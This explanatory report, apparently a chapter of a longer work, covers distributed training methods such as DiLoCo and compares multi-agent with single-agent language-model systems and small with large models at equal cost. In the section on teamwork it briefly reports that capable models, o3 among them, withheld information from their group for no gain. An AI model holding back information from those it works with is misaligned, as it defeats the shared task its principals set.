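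Companies have trained models across more than one data centre. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings, according to Epoch AI, and Nvidia tested the approach with a 340-billion-parameter model at two sites 1,000 kilometres apart. Microsoft had signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies to connect its data centres, according to the chip analyst Dylan Patel, quoted in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single sites where they can get the power, because long links add points of failure and need permits in many places.

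### Exchanging less data

Sites with slower links can exchange data less often. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the text for many steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each site calculates how far its parameters have moved from their starting values.
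4. The sites average these changes, update the shared model and begin again from there.

If the sites exchange data every 500 steps instead of every step, their copies of the model diverge between exchanges, and averaging their separate changes gives a worse update than calculating one from all the text together. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that DiLoCo loses little performance even with 500 steps between exchanges, but that the loss grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that trend continued, training at 10,000 sites would take about six times the compute for the same result.

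Other results are more favourable. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) cites work in which DiLoCo matched or beat ordinary data parallelism with the same compute, although it also says that communicating less makes the averaging worse. *DeToNATION* (From, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a different method, which exchanges only part of the gradients, reached a similar loss to full exchange and ran substantially faster.

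A version called Decoupled DiLoCo no longer makes the sites wait for one another. Conventional training keeps thousands of identical chips almost perfectly synchronised, which becomes harder as their number grows (Douillard, 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo*). By DeepMind's own figures, reported in NeuronFeed's *Google DeepMind unveils Decoupled DiLoCo for distributed AI training*, the new method needed 0.84 gigabits per second of bandwidth across eight data centres, compared with 198 for ordinary data parallelism. DeepMind also reports that in a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent failures, the method kept 88 percent of its efficiency, while standard methods kept 27 percent.

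Some groups train models over the internet, where a typical home connection can upload about 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 at that speed, with an exchange after every step, would take about 5,000 years. The company Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on computers that worked separately for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 7 minutes exchanging data. INTELLECT-1 scored about as well as another small model from the same period trained with similar compute, which suggests that the slow links reduced its performance only modestly.

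By the end of 2025, the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest conventional ones. Internet runs were growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for conventional runs, and would catch up in five and a half years if both trends held. Epoch AI doubts that the trends will hold. It expects slow links to be a smaller obstacle than finding enough computers, and thinks internet runs could grow 50 to 5,000 times larger before the supply of computers limits them.

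### A finished model needs far fewer chips

A model trained across many sites can run at a single site. Training Epoch AI's imagined model would take about 3.7 million chips. At one byte for each of its 72 trillion parameters, the finished model would take up 72,000 gigabytes, which would fit in the memory of 900 H100 chips, or about 13 racks at 72 chips per rack.

Running a model has its own speed limit, because each new token depends on the one before. With 100 layers, two multiplications per layer and 9 microseconds per multiplication, a token takes at least 1.8 milliseconds. The table shows what happens if the operator splits the chips between two sites.

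| Arrangement | Delay added to each token | Greatest speed |
|---|---|---|
| One site | none | 550 tokens per second |
| Half the layers at each of two sites, 1,000 km apart | 10 milliseconds | 85 tokens per second |
| Half the layers at each of two sites, 4,800 km apart | 48 milliseconds | 20 tokens per second |
| Every multiplication split between two sites, 4,800 km apart | 4.8 seconds | 0.2 tokens per second |

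People speak at about 3 tokens per second, so a model with half its layers on each side of a continent could still generate text faster than a person talks. This fits Sandberg's estimate that a human-speed mind could be larger than a planet. But a 100,000-token chain of reasoning would take about 83 minutes instead of 3. The operator could keep the chips busy by running many conversations at once, so distance would slow each conversation more than it reduced total output.

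### When do slow links turn one mind into several?

Whether a finished model is one mind depends on how its parts share information while it works on a problem. During DiLoCo training, the copies at different sites have different parameters between exchanges, but this matters little because training ends with a single set of parameters.

The model with half its layers at each site is still one mind by the definition used here, because every token passes through both halves. Two complete copies that exchange messages are harder to classify. Written text carries far less information than the internal states a model computes for each token, so a copy that sends only text seems to share very little.

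But an identical copy can rebuild those states from the text if it receives every token. Suppose two copies on opposite sides of a continent each write 100 tokens per second and send each other everything they write. With a delay of 24 milliseconds, each would be only two or three tokens behind the other. At 10,000 tokens per second, each would be 240 tokens behind, enough for them to follow different lines of thought before either could respond. There is no sharp boundary between one mind and two, but the copies become less like one mind as they write more between messages and leave more of their working out of those messages.

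The main barrier to today's copies sharing everything is therefore the amount they would have to read, rather than the distance between them. If 1,000 copies each wrote 100 tokens per second, each copy would have to read 99,900 tokens per second from the others. Total reading would grow roughly as the square of the number of copies. Exchanging short summaries avoids most of that reading, but the copies remain separate minds that cooperate.

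## Do several copies of a model outperform one copy on the same budget?

Several copies of a model that exchange messages usually do no better than one copy working alone on the same budget. The clearest exceptions are tasks whose parts can be done separately. Researchers test this by keeping the model fixed and changing only how the work is divided, but the results depend heavily on how they define an equal budget.

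In these tests, an agent is one running copy of a model with its own context, the text it can read while it works. A multi-agent system is a group of agents that exchange messages.

### Extra agents are also extra attempts

When five agents answer a question, read one another's answers, and then answer again, the model has run ten times. If the team beats a single run, the discussion may have helped, but the extra attempts alone might have helped just as much. A fair comparison gives a single agent the same resources, which it could use to reason for longer or to answer the question several times and take the most common answer.

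A majority vote works because correct answers can outnumber the wrong ones. If each answer has a 67 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, the majority of five answers is right about 80 percent of the time.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, uses results that Choi and colleagues published in 2025 to show how much the comparison matters. These are averages over 14 pairings of a model with a test:

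| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One run | 67.0% |
| Debate among five agents | 71.5% |
| Vote among five separate answers | 74.7% |

Debate seems to add 4.5 points over a single run, but it scores about 3 points lower than the vote. The vote also takes less compute, because it uses the answers the five agents gave before debating. It falls short of 80 percent, probably because some questions are hard for every copy of a model.

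A debate costs more than its number of runs suggests, because the agents have to read each other's messages. Suppose K agents answer in each of T rounds, and from the second round on, each reads the latest answer from every other agent. Let r be the answer's share of all the tokens in an ordinary run, including the prompt. The debate then costs as much as this number of separate runs:

k = KT + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

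With five agents, two rounds and r = 1/2, the debate uses as much of the budget as 20 separate runs. The second term is the budget used for reading, which grows roughly as the square of the number of agents.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes a rule for judging such comparisons. To show that teamwork helps, a researcher must give the single agent at least as many resources as the team. To show that it doesn't, the researcher need only find a single agent that does as well with no more resources than the team.

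### What a message can and can't add

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that a single agent has an advantage in principle. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in the single agent's context, and M the messages that agents write from C. A theorem called the data processing inequality then gives:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

The mutual information I(Y; C) measures how much the context C reduces uncertainty about the answer Y. A summary of a long document adds no evidence to what the document contains, and it may leave out the sentence that settles a question.

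The consequence for accuracy follows in three steps:

1. Take the best possible rule for answering from the messages alone.
2. An agent with the full context can write the same messages itself and apply the same rule, which gives it the same error rate.
3. It may also find a better rule that uses the rest of the context, so its lowest possible error rate is never higher than the team's.

This assumes an agent that makes perfect use of its context. Real models overlook things in long or cluttered text, and Tran and Kiela accept that a well-designed team may do better in those cases. A short, accurate summary can be more useful to these models than the full text.

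The argument also concerns information, not computation. The number 3,233 already determines its prime factors, so a message saying they are 53 and 61 adds no information in this sense, though it saves the reader the work of finding them. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves a similar theorem for agents that all receive the same evidence, and points out that the theorem doesn't settle whether debate or voting does better when both use the same number of tokens. A real model can improve its answer by doing more computation on the same evidence, and a debate is one way to do that.

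Teams also don't have to discard the original context. In one design that Tran and Kiela tested, every worker receives the original question and the results of earlier steps, so it misses only the reasoning that earlier workers left out of their messages. The inequality doesn't apply when agents gather new evidence by searching the web or running a program, because their messages then contain information that wasn't in the original context.

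### One agent and a team on chains of facts

Tran and Kiela tested their prediction on FRAMES and MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require several facts in sequence. An example would be asking who was mayor of a novelist's birthplace in the year her first book came out. The models were Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They limited each system's thinking tokens, the tokens it writes while reasoning before its final answer.

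The study compared a single agent with five kinds of team, including the following three. In the sequential design, a planner divides the question into steps, workers carry them out in order, and a final agent combines the results. In the debate, two agents each answer the question and criticise each other, and a judge chooses between them. In the ensemble, several agents answer separately and a judge picks the best answer. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four models and two sets of questions.

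| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent | Sequential team | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

Debate outperforms the single agent only at 100 tokens, which is too few for any of the systems to reason usefully. The single agent's lead is clearest at 1,000 tokens, and by 10,000 tokens the debate and the ensemble nearly match it.

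The systems had the same token limit but used different amounts of it. With a limit of 10,000 tokens, Qwen3-30B scored 26.3 percent on FRAMES using about 1,300 tokens as a single agent, 24.0 percent using 4,100 in the debate, and 26.3 percent using 5,600 in the ensemble. The single agent was much more efficient, but because it usually stopped early, the test doesn't show how well it could have done with 5,000 tokens. A team may still make good use of tokens that a single agent would leave unused.

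Debate did better than the single agent in one case, when Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the four models, was tested on MuSiQue. Debate was ahead at every token limit, by 3 to 5 points from 500 tokens upwards. At 5,000 tokens it scored 47.0 percent, against 41.9 percent for the single agent. When Tran and Kiela told the single agent to consider several interpretations of the question before answering, its score rose to 45.5 percent, which closed most of the gap. The Gemini comparisons are also less exact because Google's software sometimes exceeds the limit.

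The two approaches often failed on different questions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a limit of 1,000 tokens, both the single agent and the sequential team answered 265 of the 1,175 MuSiQue questions correctly. The single agent alone got another 124 right, and the team alone got 72. The team considered about twice as many names of people, places and other things, which sometimes uncovered the answer but more often led it away from the question. A judge that picked the right answer whenever either had it would have scored 39 percent, compared with 33 percent for the single agent. Differences between attempts can therefore be useful if something can tell which attempt is right.

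### Financial analysis and a planning game

Questions with short answers need little interaction with the outside world. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, studied longer tasks in which agents search, run programs and respond to the results. They tested 260 combinations of model, team design and task, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. There were four team designs:

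- Independent agents work alone, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them.
- A centralised team has a coordinator that assigns work and checks the results.
- In a decentralised team, the agents debate with one another.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator, but its members can also send messages directly.

The table gives average success rates. The changes are relative to the single agent, so a rise from 34.9 to 63.1 percent counts as a gain of 80.8 percent.

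| Test | One agent | Best team | Change with best team | Change with worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9.2% | −35% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 66.4% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 35.0% | +1.7% | −19% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2.1% | −15% |
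| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The average change over all tests and designs was −0.3 percent, but every design improved results in financial analysis and worsened them in PlanCraft.

Records of the agents' work suggest why. To make a wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted it. A centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting was necessary. In the financial tasks, one agent could read news, another company filings and a third information about operations, and a coordinator could combine what they found.

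The 70 percent loss came from the independent design, which joined outputs together without taking a vote, so it is better evidence against that method than against teamwork in general. Even the best design lost 39 percent, which is stronger evidence that dividing a strictly sequential task harms performance.

Kim and colleagues gave the single agent and the teams the same limit on total rounds of work, and matched their reasoning tokens at an average of 4,800 per attempt. But they also report that a single agent had about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens as a centralised team, with almost equal overall success rates, so the teams used more tokens in total. The extra tokens make the teams' losses stronger evidence against using teams, though they may also explain some of the gain in financial analysis.

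### Is there a threshold at 45 percent?

Kim and colleagues fitted a formula to their results and concluded that extra agents tend to lower performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 percent of the time. A strong agent leaves less for a team to improve, but coordination still uses part of the budget. In 15 of 16 cases on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, this rule correctly predicted whether a team would help.

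The pattern is plausible, but the exact threshold is uncertain. It is calculated by dividing one coefficient by another, and the first, for the number of agents, is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The evidence for the second also weakened when Kim and colleagues accounted for similarities between results from the same test, and they describe it as a direction rather than a confirmed effect. WorkBench is an exception to the pattern, since a decentralised team did slightly better there even though the single agent's success rate was 63 percent. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), the journal version of the study, describes the threshold as a practical rule for choosing a design, not a universal principle.

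The formula predicts only about 37 percent of the variation in scores that it was not fitted to (cross-validated R² = 0.373). A version that uses just the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so detailed measures of coordination add very little. The full formula still picked the best of the five designs in 87 percent of held-out cases from the same tests, compared with 20 percent for a random choice.

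### The cost of coordination

Messages take up rounds of work that agents could have spent on the task. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, a single agent took an average of 7.2 turns, where a turn is one round of reasoning and response. Independent agents took 11.4 in total, decentralised teams 26.1, centralised teams 27.7 and hybrid teams 44.3. Their fitted curve for n agents is:

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

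Doubling the team from three agents to six nearly triples the number of turns, from about 24 to 69. On a fixed budget, that leaves each agent less for its own reasoning. The exact exponent relating turns to team size is not reliable, because Kim and colleagues fitted the curve to averages for very different designs. Three independent agents need fewer than half as many turns as three that debate.

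One agent can often do the work of several without these messages. In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, Xiaoxiao Li (2026) rewrote the roles in teams of three or four agents as sets of instructions for a single agent. On tests of mathematics, programming and multi-step questions, the single agent scored between 2 points lower and 4 points higher than the teams, and used 54 percent fewer tokens on average. The experiment used GPT-4o-mini, an old model, and counted a program as correct if its syntax was valid, so it mainly shows that many teams divide a procedure unnecessarily. Li expects the method to fail where agents must make independent attempts, hold private information, argue for opposing sides or run on different models.

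Teamwork can be difficult even when models can send messages without penalty. *More Capable, Less Cooperative* describes an experiment that instructed eight models to maximise their group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17 percent of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50 percent. Several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it. Better protocols or small rewards for sharing improved the results, so some of the loss comes from how current models behave in groups and could shrink with training. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports a similar problem in programming, where two models working together did worse than one alone.

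### Why debate often loses to voting

The result from Choi and colleagues fits a broader pattern. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi collected 516 multi-agent configurations from nine studies and compared them with several kinds of single-agent baseline. The teams' accuracy averaged 4.2 percentage points lower than that of baselines that used repeated samples or a matched budget. The gap was 5.1 points against repeated samples and 1.2 points against matched budgets. Of the 123 teams that beat a single run and also had a sampled baseline, 53 lost their advantage when compared with that baseline.

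The audit's sample isn't representative of teams in general, because six of its nine studies were designed to examine multi-agent systems sceptically and one study supplied 180 of the 516 configurations. Without that study, the average deficit falls from 4.2 to 2.9 points. The audit also includes Tran and Kiela's results and some of Kim and colleagues' results, so it isn't independent of their work. It supports the conclusion that teams have no consistent advantage, but it is weaker evidence that they are consistently worse.

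Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a new experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on 250 questions from the MMLU-Pro test. Five copies that debated for three rounds scored 56.7 percent and used about 19,600 tokens per question. A vote among 16 separate answers scored 58.1 percent and used about 14,000. The difference in scores is within the margin of error, but the debate clearly had no large advantage.

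The debate made the agents agree more, including on wrong answers. All five ended with the same wrong answer on 16.4 percent of the questions, compared with 2.4 percent for five separate attempts. Voting is less useful when agents copy each other, because it depends on differences between their answers.

A simple model from the same paper shows when discussion helps. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent switches to the right answer with probability u, and a right agent switches to a wrong one with probability v. The share of right agents then moves towards:

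u / (u + v)

If agents correct 20 percent of their wrong answers (u) and abandon 10 percent of their right ones (v), the share of right answers moves towards two-thirds. Accuracy therefore rises if it starts at 50 percent and falls if it starts at 80 percent. This might partly explain why teams do worse when the single agent is strong, although the switching rates probably differ between models. A reliable external check, such as a test that rejects most wrong changes, would lower v and let accuracy settle much closer to 100 percent.

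### Tasks that divide cleanly

The best evidence for dividing work comes from the financial tasks, but dividing a task that has separate parts doesn't always help. In *WybeCoder*, Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (2026) had models write programs along with mathematical proofs that the programs were correct. Such a proof breaks naturally into smaller goals, and the researchers compared giving each goal to a different agent with having 16 agents each try the whole problem without communicating.

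Claude Opus 4.5 solved 74.1 percent of the problems with separate attempts and 66.7 percent with divided goals. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did worse when they divided the work, while Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better, solving 57.7 percent with divided goals and 55.6 percent with separate attempts. The divided system could use up to 1,024 turns, compared with 512 for the separate attempts. On harder problems, such as proving that a sorting program works, Gloeckle and colleagues saw the divided system keep making progress over hundreds of model calls, but they describe this evidence as anecdotal.

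Separate attempts work well here because a computer can check each proof. If one attempt succeeds 10 percent of the time, at least one of 16 independent attempts succeeds about 81 percent of the time, and the checker can identify it without any discussion between the copies. A single agent could make the same attempts one after another for the same number of tokens, so the benefit of using several copies at once is speed.

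Speed can justify a team even when accuracy is equal. Ten agents working in parallel, each writing 10,000 tokens at 100 tokens per second, finish in 100 seconds, while one agent takes nearly 17 minutes to write the same total. Most of these studies match tokens or rounds, so their results don't reflect the time saved.

### Evidence that no single agent has

Messages between agents can add information when the agents hold different evidence. Suppose three agents each know the result of one fair coin toss, and the question is whether the number of heads is odd or even. All three results together determine the answer, but knowing only one or two leaves odd and even equally likely. The data processing inequality gives no reason to prefer a single agent that sees only one of the results.

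It does give a reason to put the evidence in one place when possible. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with a choice among four candidates. All five agents knew four facts that favoured the wrong candidate, and each also knew two of six further facts that favoured the right one.

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Vote among five agents with partial evidence | 7.7% | about 4,000 |
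| Vote among 30 answers from partial evidence | 1.0% | about 23,000 |
| Debate among five agents with partial evidence | 18.2% | about 23,600 |
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5% | 777 |

Debate beat voting, because voting can't supply crucial facts that the voters lack. But debate did worse than random guessing, which would score 25 percent. Every agent mentioned all of its private facts in only 6 percent of cases. Messages taken from unrelated questions gave a higher score than the real debate, 24.8 percent, so the gain over voting may not have come from sharing evidence. The model was again Llama 3.1 8B, and a stronger one might share its facts more reliably.

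Agents that each hold private evidence have to communicate, but they don't necessarily do it well. An organisation might have good reasons to keep the evidence separate, such as medical confidentiality. Without such a reason, giving all the evidence to one agent is simpler and, in this test, far more accurate.

### More text than one agent can read

A single agent can't read all the material at once if it is too long for its context. Suppose a task involves 5 million tokens of documents and a model can read 1 million at a time. Five agents could each read 1 million tokens and send summaries to a sixth agent. A single agent would have to read the documents in stages and keep notes. Its notes would lose information just as messages between agents do, so Tran and Kiela's argument no longer favours the single agent. The team would also finish sooner, because its agents read in parallel.

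There is little direct evidence on how much teams gain in this situation. Tran and Kiela tested a related prediction by corrupting part of the reasoning that Qwen3-30B had written before it gave its answer. When they replaced 30 percent of the tokens with random ones, the single agent stayed ahead of the sequential team. At 70 percent, the team was clearly better. When they added irrelevant sentences instead, the single agent stayed ahead throughout. The test shows that a team can be more robust to corrupted text, but it doesn't show that a team reads long documents better, because only the model's own reasoning was changed.

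Web research suits separate contexts because agents can follow different leads and return only what they find. Anthropic's 2025 post *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes such a system. Kim and colleagues cite the post as reporting that agents used 15 times more tokens, but they don't give the baseline. According to Tran and Kiela, Anthropic itself attributes much of the apparent advantage of multi-agent systems to the extra computation. A company may have good reason to pay for a team that uses 15 times the tokens if the answer is valuable enough and one agent can't use them well, but that doesn't show that the team would beat one agent on the same budget.

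## Can many small models outperform one large model at equal cost?

Many small models can outperform one large model at equal cost, but the clearest cases are tasks where a program scores every attempt and keeps the best. On multiple-choice questions without such a check, teams of copies of a small model did much worse than a single run of a larger model from the same family. The most direct way to test whether many smaller minds do better than a larger one is to compare models of different sizes. Comparing several copies of a model with one copy of the same model on an equal budget can't settle the question.

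### An 8-billion-parameter model against a 70-billion-parameter one

*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) compared two of Meta's Llama 3.1 models on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro. It measured compute as the estimated running time on the same chips, including the time to load parameters from memory. The larger model, with 70 billion parameters, reasoned step by step and answered each question once. The smaller model, with 8 billion, used majority voting, revision of its own answers, debate, or mixture-of-agents. In mixture-of-agents, several copies of the model each write an answer, the next layer of copies reads those answers and writes new ones, and a final copy combines the last set.

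The large model scored 64.3 percent. With the same compute, the best arrangement of the small model scored about 13 points lower. No arrangement reached 53 percent, even with more compute than the large model used. The margin of error is about 3 points, so chance doesn't explain the gap.

Wunderlich and colleagues also mixed the two sizes in one team, with 15 draft answers and one final answer per question:

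| | Small model writes the final answer | Large model writes the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Small model writes the drafts | 51.2% | 52.9% |
| Large model writes the drafts | 69.6% | 71.4% |

When the small model wrote the drafts, having the large model write the final answer added less than 2 points. Nearly all of the team's ability came from the models that did the original reasoning.

Voting can't help when a small model's most common answer to a question is wrong. If the model picks the right answer 30 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 40 percent of the time, extra votes make the wrong answer more likely to win.

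However, the experiment used two versions of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, and neither is a reasoning model. It also stored each parameter in only 4 bits, which may have harmed the small model more. Some earlier studies found that small models with repeated sampling beat larger ones, but several of them counted only arithmetic, not the time needed to load parameters. The result is good evidence about one older model family on questions with short answers, but weaker evidence about agents that work for hours and can test their results.

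### Ten teams of ten agents

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) tested agents of that kind by giving 12 long tasks to Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. The tasks included writing fast code for graphics chips, completing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, and locating a source of groundwater pollution. Each agent worked for 12 hours, except on one task that ran for six, and a program scored the results.

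The researchers spent a budget of 100 agents in three ways:

- 100 agents worked separately, and only the best result counted.
- Ten teams of ten agents worked separately, and only the best team's result counted. Members of a team shared a message board and had no manager.
- All 100 agents worked as one team with a single message board.

Ten teams of ten beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27 percent higher on average. They also beat a single team of 100 by 8 to 30 percent on all four tasks where the researchers tested one. The table shows six of the 12 comparisons with separate agents. Higher scores are better in every row, but the units differ.

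| Task | Best of 100 separate agents | Best of ten teams of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Completing mathematical proofs | 19.0 | 54.8 |
| Chip code for one layer of a network | 11.8 | 16.5 |
| Classifying the nodes of a network | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Placing advertisements on a grid | 77.3 | 77.8 |
| Choosing which data to label | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Chip code for producing one token at a time | 2.36 | 2.16 |

Teams gained most where separate agents rarely made much progress. They gained almost nothing on the advertisements, where ten separate agents already came close to the best score any method reached. On the last task almost every attempt failed, so team members had little to share.

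Wang and colleagues compared the small model with a large one at equal cost. They priced each Qwen agent at about $18 to $22 for its share of the chips, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at a list price per token. A team of ten Qwen agents cost about as much as one or two GPT-5.6 Sol agents. On a budget that covered five GPT-5.6 Sol agents, the Qwen teams did better on four of eight tasks. On the proofs, the best of eight Qwen teams scored 52.0, compared with 47.9 for the best of five GPT-5.6 Sol agents. When the researchers priced Qwen by the token as well, its teams did better on six of the eight tasks.

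Equal cost in dollars doesn't mean equal compute. OpenAI's price may also cover research and profit, while Qwen's cost covers only hardware, and OpenAI doesn't publish the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. The result shows that a buyer can sometimes get more from a small model for the same money, but not that small networks make better use of the same number of operations. Each task also had only 10 or 11 team runs, so the "best of ten teams" score is little more than the highest score observed.

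### Why a middle team size wins

When only the best result counts, variation between attempts is useful. Suppose four attempts score 40, 50, 60 and 90. One attempt chosen at random scores 60 on average, the better of two chosen at random averages about 73, and the best of all four scores 90.

Wang and colleagues describe this with a formula for the expected best score. Let B be the total number of agents and k the number in each team, so that B/k is the number of teams:

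V = μ + σ × √(2 ln(B/k))

μ is the mean score of a team of size k, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much such teams' scores vary. The second term is a bonus for choosing the best of several attempts. With one team, ln(1) = 0, so there is no bonus.

The square-root approximation overstates the bonus when there are few teams. The exact multipliers of σ are 2.51 for 100 attempts, 1.54 for ten and 0 for one. The next table applies them to classifying the nodes of a network.

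| Arrangement | Mean score | Standard deviation | Bonus | Expected best | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 separate agents | 52.1 | 11.8 | 29.6 | 81.7 | 81.5 |
| Ten teams of ten | 79.0 | 8.5 | 13.1 | 92.1 | 95.1 |
| One team of 100 | not stated | not stated | 0 | its own mean | about 88 or less |

The hundred agents get a large bonus but start from a low mean. A single team gets no bonus, so it would need a mean above 92 to match the ten teams. The single team's measured score follows from the finding that ten teams beat it by at least 8 percent. Two teams of 50 both reached the maximum of 100 on this task, so ten isn't always the best size.

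Larger teams don't reliably score higher on average. The average score fell on all four tasks when teams grew from 64 to 100 agents. One likely reason is copying, which spreads good ideas quickly but draws everyone towards the same approach. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a new best solution within ten minutes of its discovery. The software may also have contributed to the decline, because the message board's index didn't show every post in the largest teams. The researchers also ran each team of 100 only once or twice.

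The formula assumes that scores follow a bell curve, and it correctly predicted whether teams would win on nine of the 12 tasks. It failed badly on tasks where many runs scored close to zero, because those scores made the standard deviation misleadingly large.

Team members also used 1.0 to 2.2 times as many tokens as an agent working alone, depending on the task. The extra tokens probably explain little of the teams' advantage in the table. Doubling the number of separate agents to 200 would raise their multiplier only from 2.51 to 2.75, adding about 3 points, while the teams led by nearly 14.

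The same formula can compare a small model with a large one. Suppose one run of the large model costs as much as ten runs of the small model, and the scores of both vary by the same amount. With a budget of 20 small runs, the large model does better if its mean score is at least 1.3 standard deviations higher. The lead it needs falls to 0.73 standard deviations with a budget of 1,000 small runs. A larger budget therefore tends to favour the model with the higher mean, because each extra attempt by the small model adds less.

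GPT-5.6 Sol didn't fully benefit from this because its scores varied little on several tasks. Extra runs on those tasks added little, which gave the Qwen teams, whose scores varied more, a chance to catch up.

### When to add agents and when to strengthen one

For many questions, no program can score the answers. In *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, Liu, Kong and Pei (2026) analyse this case mathematically for questions with two possible answers, where agents decide by majority vote. They measure performance as bias, which is twice the accuracy minus one, so a coin toss has a bias of 0 and an agent that is always right has a bias of 1.

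A builder can spend a budget on strengthening one agent, for example by letting it reason for longer, or on running many weaker agents and combining their votes. Over some range, the single agent's bias rises as x^β, where x is the compute it uses and β is measured for the task.

An agent can read only a limited number of messages. A context of a million tokens holds 1,000 messages of 1,000 tokens each. Beyond that number, the votes must pass through a tree, in which small groups vote, groups of those results vote, and so on. For groups of b agents, each layer multiplies a small bias by:

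α = γ × (ρ + (1 − ρ) × g)

- g is the gain from a vote when errors are independent and messages are perfect. For groups of five, it is 1.875.
- ρ is the correlation between the agents' errors. It is 0 when errors are independent and close to 1 when the agents nearly always fail together.
- γ measures how well votes survive communication. It is 1 minus twice the chance that a reader gets a vote wrong.

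If five agents are each right 55 percent of the time (a bias of 0.10) and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 59.3 percent of the time (a bias of 0.19).

When α is above 1, each layer strengthens a weak signal until accuracy levels off. When α is 1 or less, each layer loses part of the signal, and a very deep tree does no better than a coin toss. This sudden change is the phase transition in the paper's title.

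In a tree with α above 1, the bias grows as N^s, where N is the number of agents and s = ln(α)/ln(b). Adding agents is better than strengthening a single agent when s is greater than β, provided that accuracy has not yet levelled off. The table gives examples for groups of five.

| Correlation of errors (ρ) | Votes misread | Gain per layer (α) | Exponent s | Agents needed to double the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
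| 0 | 0% | 1.88 | 0.39 | 6 times as many |
| 0.3 | 5% | 1.45 | 0.23 | 20 times as many |
| 0.6 | 5% | 1.22 | 0.12 | about 300 times as many |
| 0.6 | 15% | 0.95 | below 0 | no number is enough |

If β is 0.2, adding agents is better in the top two rows, and strengthening one agent is better in the others. Shared errors matter a great deal, and copies of one model are especially likely to share them.

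The exponent s stays below 1/2 for groups of any size, even with independent errors and perfect messages, so doubling a small bias always takes more than four times as many agents. A crowd of voting agents therefore has diminishing returns, as a single growing network does.

There can also be a limit to how much accuracy improves as agents are added. Suppose agents estimate a number and the system averages their estimates. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, ten agents reduce the mean squared error to 37 percent of one agent's, and 100 agents reduce it to 31 percent. No number of agents can bring it below 30 percent, because averaging doesn't remove an error that they all share. To reduce it further, the builder needs better agents or agents whose errors are less correlated.

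Liu, Kong and Pei checked these thresholds only in simulations that use the model's own assumptions. Their β also describes how an agent improves with more compute per task, not with more parameters. Using the thresholds to choose between a small and a large model would require measuring how bias rises with model size on the task at hand. The formulas are most useful for showing which quantities to measure before adding agents.

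### Training several small networks instead of a larger one

A builder can also split a training budget among several networks. In an ensemble, the networks learn separately and the system averages their predictions for each token, so they don't need to exchange written messages.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked which approach is better when text is scarce but compute is not. They trained every network on the same 200 million tokens, repeated many times, then fitted curves to the results to estimate the lowest loss each approach could reach.

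| What the builder increases without limit | Estimated lowest loss |
|---|---|
| Size of a single network | 3.43 |
| Number of 300-million-parameter networks | 3.34 |
| Number of such networks, with settings tuned for ensembles | 3.27 |
| Both the number and the size of the networks | 3.17 |

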